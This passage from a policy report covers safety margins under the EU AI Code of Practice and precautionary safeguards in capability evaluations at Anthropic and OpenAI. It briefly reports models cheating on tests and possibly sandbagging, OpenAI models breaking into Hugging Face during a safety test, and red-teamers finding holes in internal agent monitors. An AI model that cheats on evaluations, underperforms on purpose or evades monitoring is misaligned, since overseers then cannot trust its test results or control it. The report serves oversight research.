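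Appendix 3.4 says evaluation teams need enough computing power for long runs and repeat runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It also requires outside evaluators for most models. A provider that cannot find qualified ones must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which in practice means a wider margin.

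These standards apply to the full assessment. Between full assessments, providers run "lighter-touch" tests at points they choose themselves, and these tests do not have to meet the elicitation standard. A provider that uses these tests to show that a model in training is still below a tier therefore needs a larger allowance for under-elicitation.

### When a model counts as no riskier than an old one

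A separate margin applies when a provider seeks to have a model qualify under Appendix 2 as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, which exempts it from outside evaluation and the six-monthly reports. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code appeared or have passed the full assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". The provider must also build in "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error.

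The size of that margin matters because comparing two noisy scores is less precise than comparing one score with a fixed limit. If each model attempts a separate set of 200 independent tasks and passes about 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing an equally capable or stronger model to one in twenty, a provider would need the new model to score about 8 points lower than the other. Using the same tasks for both models would usually reduce the error, because a hard set of tasks lowers both scores.

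### What changed between the drafts

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, open for comment until January 2025, called for a "considerable safety margin" that reflected under-elicitation, improvement after deployment and general uncertainty in the evidence. It did not give a number for the margin. The final text replaced "considerable" with "appropriate" and is less specific than an earlier version about the work related to the margin.

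| Subject | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the margin | "Considerable", no number | "Appropriate for the systemic risk", no number |
| Safeguards | Separate "margin of safety" where the risk would otherwise be unacceptable | Part of the same margin |
| Tests during training | For example, after every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute | At points the provider chooses and justifies |
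| Elicitation effort | Suggested target of 75% of the engineering hours spent on the largest non-safety project, for the highest risks | State of the art, matching likely misusers and expected use |
| Model Report | Reasoning, and conditions under which the conclusions fail | The same, with details of the margins |

The 75% target was one of many "key performance indicators", which the drafters described as preliminary. For lower risks, the target was 33%. The third draft, from March 2025, removed all the indicators and strengthened the reporting commitments instead.

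*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, still called parts of the draft "overly complex, inflexible" and expressed concern that they would use up limited risk-management resources.

Dropping the elicitation target probably does little harm to the margin, because hours of work are a poor measure of how much ability testers have drawn out. OpenAI, for example, tripled one model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two settings. Dropping the example of a two- to fourfold increase in compute matters more, because the growth allowed between tests determines part of the margin's size. However, the final version improves on the draft by requiring providers to report their margins to the regulator.

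### How a provider might write the clause

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company's framework could look like under the Code. METR notes that the text may not fully meet the Code and does not necessarily represent its own idea of a good framework. The draft's clause on margins closely follows Measure 4.1. It adds that the allowance for under-elicitation might be based on historical precedent, and the allowance for safeguards on the probability that someone circumvents them, but it does not give a size for either allowance.

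The sample is more specific about tiers and testing. Its tier for cyberattacks begins when a fully elicited model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. It calls for light tests at each doubling of effective compute. It also has the company estimate when its models will pass the current tiers, giving 10th, 50th and 90th percentile dates.

A company could adopt this clause word for word and still have almost no margin. For example, it might use an eight-hour tier but measure it at an 80% success rate, the rate for which AISI has published estimates. By those estimates, the leading models are either two doublings below the tier or well past it, depending on the token budget. A useful clause would therefore state the token budget, the trigger, and the allowance for each error. METR's template for developers behind the frontier comes closer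 because it has them publish the trigger.

The AISI figures also suggest that leading models have already passed the sample's cyber tier, which dates from August 2025. Under Measure 4.1, a company with such a model would have to define a higher tier.

### What companies disclose and what the Commission has done

The public policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI give no figure for the margin, even though Anthropic's July 2026 version appeared a year after the Code. The companies may still be complying, since the AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and Model Reports that may contain more, but the public cannot tell whether those documents do.

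Companies disclose more about elicitation than about their safety margins. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight companies' reporting with Appendix 3.2. Its examples include flexible token limits in hacking tests and counting a model as successful if any of five attempts succeeds. These methods reduce the risk of a score that is too low, but they do not show how far below a tier a model had to score before the company would release it.

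The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission only gained the power to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls on 2 August 2026. Recent amendments postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*.

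In its published answers to questions about AI agents, the European Commission cites Appendix 3.2 as one of the places where the Code requires providers to consider how a model acts when it has tools and works on its own. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary", and the passage does not address how wide the safety margin for such models should be.

### A duty without a number

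The argument for leaving a numerical margin out of the Code is that any number would soon be wrong. Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its sixfold buffer, and an EU code is harder to revise than a company policy. The drafters recommended reviews about every two years, and the tests in use may change completely in that time. The right margin also depends on the risk, since hacking scores keep rising with larger token budgets long after scores on medical questions have levelled off.

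The standard for elicitation can rise without an amendment to the Code, because the glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research and practice, which advances whenever someone finds a better method. The margin only has to be "appropriate", which a provider can achieve through "best practice", defined in the glossary as what providers of these models accept among themselves. If no provider states a figure for its margin, each can claim that leaving it out is accepted practice. However, an opening recital supports a stricter reading, since it acknowledges that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art.

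The objection is that a regulator can hardly enforce a margin of unspecified size. One provider might call a 5-point margin on the 60% suite appropriate and another a 20-point margin, and the AI Office would have to show that the first was wrong. To do that, it would need staff who understand elicitation as well as the companies do. In 2025, the drafters supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and complained that hiring rules and pay made it hard to attract such experts.

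The objection is strong but not decisive, because the provider has to justify its margin and give details for each model. The AI Office can compare reports from several companies and ask the one with the thinnest margin to explain itself. Signatories must also keep detailed descriptions of their tests, including the results, for at least ten years after a model's release and supply them on request. With these records and access to the models, the office could run its own backtests to find out whose margins had been too small.

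A numerical margin may still be useful as a default for providers without a backtest. The AI Office could set one in the continuing guidance that the drafters wanted it to issue, without changing the Code's text, and could revise the number as providers' records accumulate. The Code already contains figures where the drafters thought them workable, including the 20 business days for testing and the €1 million budget assumed for a thief.

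## Acting when tests cannot show a margin

The usual methods for sizing a margin require a test that can show how far a model is below the danger level. The strongest models now pass nearly every task that developers can run cheaply, so for some dangers these tests can no longer measure a margin. The developer then has to apply safeguards without knowing whether the model needs them, or find other evidence that it doesn't.

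### How a low score rules out danger

Developers often argue that a model is safe by showing that it lacks an ability any dangerous model would need. A model that can't answer textbook questions about growing a virus is very unlikely to guide an amateur through the work. If it fails those questions even with good elicitation, the developer can stop testing. Passing proves much less, because the work also takes planning and troubleshooting, which the questions don't test.

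How much a developer learns from a test depends on how many harmless models pass it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would pass an easy test 95% of the time. If half of all harmless models pass, a failure cuts the chance of danger to about 2%, and a pass raises it to 32%. If models improve until 95% of the harmless ones pass, a pass leaves the chance at 20%, so the developer learns nothing from it. Researchers call such a test saturated.

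Kapoor and colleagues point out that SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and three other popular benchmarks had successors within two years, and that the successors are already approaching their limits. Testers have responded by moving from short questions to long tasks in realistic settings. These tests are slower and more expensive. Experts have to judge the results, and the log of a single run can reach hundreds of millions of tokens. If a task uses the live internet, the information available to the model grows over time, so results from different years can't be compared directly.

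Harder tests also tend to have few tasks, which makes failure weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. A model that fails all of 20 independent tasks could still have a true success rate of almost 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker using the model against ten similar targets would break into at least one 78% of the time. Success is conclusive, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* observes, so a hard test can show that a model is dangerous far more easily than that it is safe.

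### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025. Its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training. The company had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below the threshold, but the model had improved on some biological proxy tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore decided to prepare stronger safeguards for its next leading model, whether or not tests showed a need for them. These ASL-3 safeguards include filters that block help with biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model's weights.

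The next model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic also ran an uplift trial, which compares people with and without a model's help. According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

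*Claude 4*, a technical primer on the models, reports that the control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. The second score is 2.53 times the first, and Anthropic had set its limit at 2.8 times. The assisted group would have reached the limit with a score of about 70%, which is well within the error. Taking the two scores at opposite ends of their error ranges gives ratios from 1.3 to 6.3. Halving the errors would have taken about four times as many participants.

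The Stack quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4 made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors", although the testers also saw substantially more risk in parts of the process. Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards and said it had not determined whether the model needed them. It noted that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold.

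Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* examined whether the tests supported Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4. The tests were too weak to show that the model was dangerous. But Anthropic's policy required them unless the company could show that the model was far enough below the threshold, and the trial alone was too imprecise to show that.

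Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests cleared the model. Instead, it kept them for later models, including Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos Preview had likely crossed the company's threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of that model's system card (the safety report published with a model). The threshold is worded much like the 2025 one, so the precaution may have put safeguards in place up to a year before a model needed them.

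However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, so acting early gave no protection on that traffic for eleven months. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic revised its earlier risk rating for known weapons after it found the gap. Contractors are easier to trace than anonymous customers, which limits the harm.

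### OpenAI's "High" ratings and Astra

OpenAI made a similar decision two months after Anthropic. In June 2025 it had announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and had set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

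In February 2026 OpenAI again treated a model as High without definitive proof, this time for hacking. The model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was the first it treated as High in that area. In late 2025 OpenAI had announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, which it described as the ability to develop working attacks on well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions. It assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer, as High, so the February decision was early by a few months at most.

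OpenAI was in the same position with Astra, one level higher. After concluding in early August that it could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI began monitoring for risky actions in all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training, and tightened security around the weights.

Over the next three and a half weeks, OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score might have been too high, because the flaws could have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while using far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

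Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built one attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of the operating system. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical level.

More testing settled the question because Astra succeeded. If it had failed on all 20 flaws and in the expert sessions, OpenAI would have had much weaker grounds for concluding that the model was below Critical. If OpenAI had waited for the final result before tightening security, Astra would have been less protected during the weeks when it was already at Critical.

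### Anthropic's line between known and new weapons

Anthropic has been less willing to act on uncertainty about a higher threshold. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, while CB-2 covers models that could replace the rare expertise a well-resourced team needs to design and use a new one. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, even though it said the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

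The company reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. An outside review by MCNAIR found that this judgement rested mostly on tests run by people. In sessions with experts and non-experts, the model had failed to show strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of, on designing RNA sequences, dated from May.

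Expert sessions are probably the best test available for such an ability, but a few people with limited time may miss what a determined team would get out of the model in a year. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic still did not consider the higher weapons threshold reached, but acknowledged substantial uncertainty.

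According to gentic.news, Anthropic added protections for both thresholds anyway. The company's verdict matters little if those protections are strong enough for CB-2, but it still determines how much protection the public gets if they are weaker than Anthropic would require for a model that had reached CB-2.

### A margin set by the burden of proof

A developer that acts when it cannot rule out danger has a safety margin, even if it never states a number. Anthropic said in 2025 that higher safeguards apply if a model reaches a threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it. The opposite rule would require safeguards only after tests had shown that the model was dangerous.

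To calculate the difference between the two rules, suppose a test suite has a 60% danger level and the developer accepts a 5% chance of error, considering only sampling error.

| Independent tasks | Act when danger cannot be ruled out | Act when danger is shown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48.6% | 71.4% | 22.8 points |
| 200 | 54.3% | 65.7% | 11.4 points |
| 1,000 | 57.5% | 62.5% | 5.1 points |

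Under the first rule, a developer with a poor test has to act sooner, so it has a reason to improve the test. Under the second, a developer with only 50 tasks could leave a model without safeguards until it scored above 71%, so it would benefit from weak testing. The allowances for under-elicitation and later improvement would further lower the score that triggers action under the first rule. If the test is saturated, the developer can't establish any upper bound and has to act.

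The precaution has drawbacks. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computers against attack. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 filters to block some harmless requests about biology. These drawbacks are modest when the safeguards are narrow. They would be much greater if the only adequate response were to stop training or withhold the model, and a developer would then have a strong incentive to decide that it could rule out the danger after all.

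### How the rule can fail

Nothing forces a developer to apply the rule evenly. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. The evidence included a survey of how its own staff used the model. In an outside review, METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

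METR eventually agreed, because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated any of them. But under the standard Anthropic had applied to Opus 4, inadequate evidence of safety at release would have been a reason for stronger safeguards.

According to rud.is, by August Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research had saturated, and the company was less confident in its conclusion. It relied partly on the observed speed of its own work, which AI had significantly increased but, in its view, not yet doubled. Like the threshold, this measure leaves no margin once the effect appears.

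A developer can also move the threshold. Obsolete reported that Anthropic's May 2025 policy did not publicly define ASL-4, the next level up, although the company announced that it had ruled out the need for it with Opus 4. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels work. Outsiders could not properly check the announcement without knowing what ASL-4 required.

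In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the August report changed some threshold definitions and narrowed the one for new weapons. A narrower definition may describe the danger better, but it also makes it easier to conclude that a model is below the threshold. A developer that changes a definition could reassure outsiders by publishing its verdict under both the old and new definitions.

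The last problem is that a warning becomes less useful when it is issued for every model. Once OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach High in hacking, the rating gave little information about any one model. This does no harm if the safeguards become standard for every model, which is roughly what happened with ASL-3 at Anthropic and with High at OpenAI. The warning for the next level then becomes the useful one, and OpenAI's statement about Astra got attention because it had not said the same of earlier models. If the company said for every release that it could not rule out Critical, it would need a finer scale to tell the models apart. gentic.news proposes intermediate warning levels, which would let a developer tighten safeguards in steps before it had to decide whether a model had crossed the main threshold.

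### METR's case against relying on tests before release

METR is known for testing models, but it has argued since early 2025 that testing a model before release can't make it safe by itself. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) first argues that crash tests work for cars because a car endangers people mainly once it is on the road, whereas an AI model can do harm before anyone outside the company uses it. A thief can steal the weights, an employee can misuse the model, or the model can pursue goals its developer never intended.

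METR still thinks testing before release is likely to be necessary. It recommends that companies also test earlier, at least before widespread internal use, forecast their next models' abilities, secure the weights, monitor how staff and AI agents use the models, and tell the public about dangerous abilities. As an example of the timing problem, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test in July 2026.

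The other problem is that the tests measure less than they used to. Cheating left METR without a robust time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it had to use other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI that improves itself.

Another test of this kind also would not settle whether models have learned to hide misbehaviour. METR explained that checking for this requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which testers don't normally get. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* now proposes that outsiders study a developer's internal incidents, whether its AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

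METR's argument is strongest for the most capable models and for dangers that arise inside the company. It applies less to a criminal who can reach the model only through the developer's service, since that person can't use it before release.

### What tests still show, and what else developers use

Capability tests still narrow the range of what a model could plausibly do. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That range is wide, but even its top is far short of a project that would take a researcher weeks. METR combined this estimate with the observation that the model was an incremental step from GPT-5, with no critical changes in its design, tools or training incentives. The test result made credible the argument that such small changes would not greatly increase capability, because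 a time horizon far above the trend would have contradicted it.

Tests also help developers decide which of two models needs more caution. Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released alongside Opus 4, raised scores in the bioweapons trial by a factor of 1.70, compared with 2.53 for Opus 4. The groups were small, so the difference could be partly due to chance, but it was consistent with the results of other tests. Anthropic applied ASL-3 only to Opus 4.

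A developer can support a release without a new upper bound by comparing the model with an older one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 argues in part that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released. This argument is sound if the decision to release Fable 5 was sound and the comparison covers the dangerous ability itself. A model that is weaker overall could still be stronger at biology, and any mistake about Fable 5 would carry over to Opus 5.

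Uplift trials measure the danger more directly than any benchmark, because they show what people can do with the model. They are slow and expensive, and in mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute listed only one among seven leading companies, Anthropic's. A written plan is also easier to produce than a weapon, so a trial that tests only planning can overstate how much a model helps with the whole task.

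Evaluators can also examine how a model reached its test score. For GPT-5, METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of the model's reasoning, which suggested that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about the model, which made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading. This evidence depends on the model's written reasoning being honest and on the company answering truthfully.

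After release, developers can watch what users do. Under ASL-3, Anthropic reviews traffic for harmful conversations that got past the filters, pays outsiders who find ways around them, and checks public forums and black markets for published methods. Monitoring can reveal a danger that every earlier test missed. The developer can then act on it if the model is hosted, but not if the model has been stolen or openly released.

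Monitoring can also fail unnoticed, as the contractors' traffic showed. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities both times. A developer that relies on monitoring because its capability tests have saturated therefore has to test the monitoring as thoroughly as it tested the model, and allow for what those tests miss.
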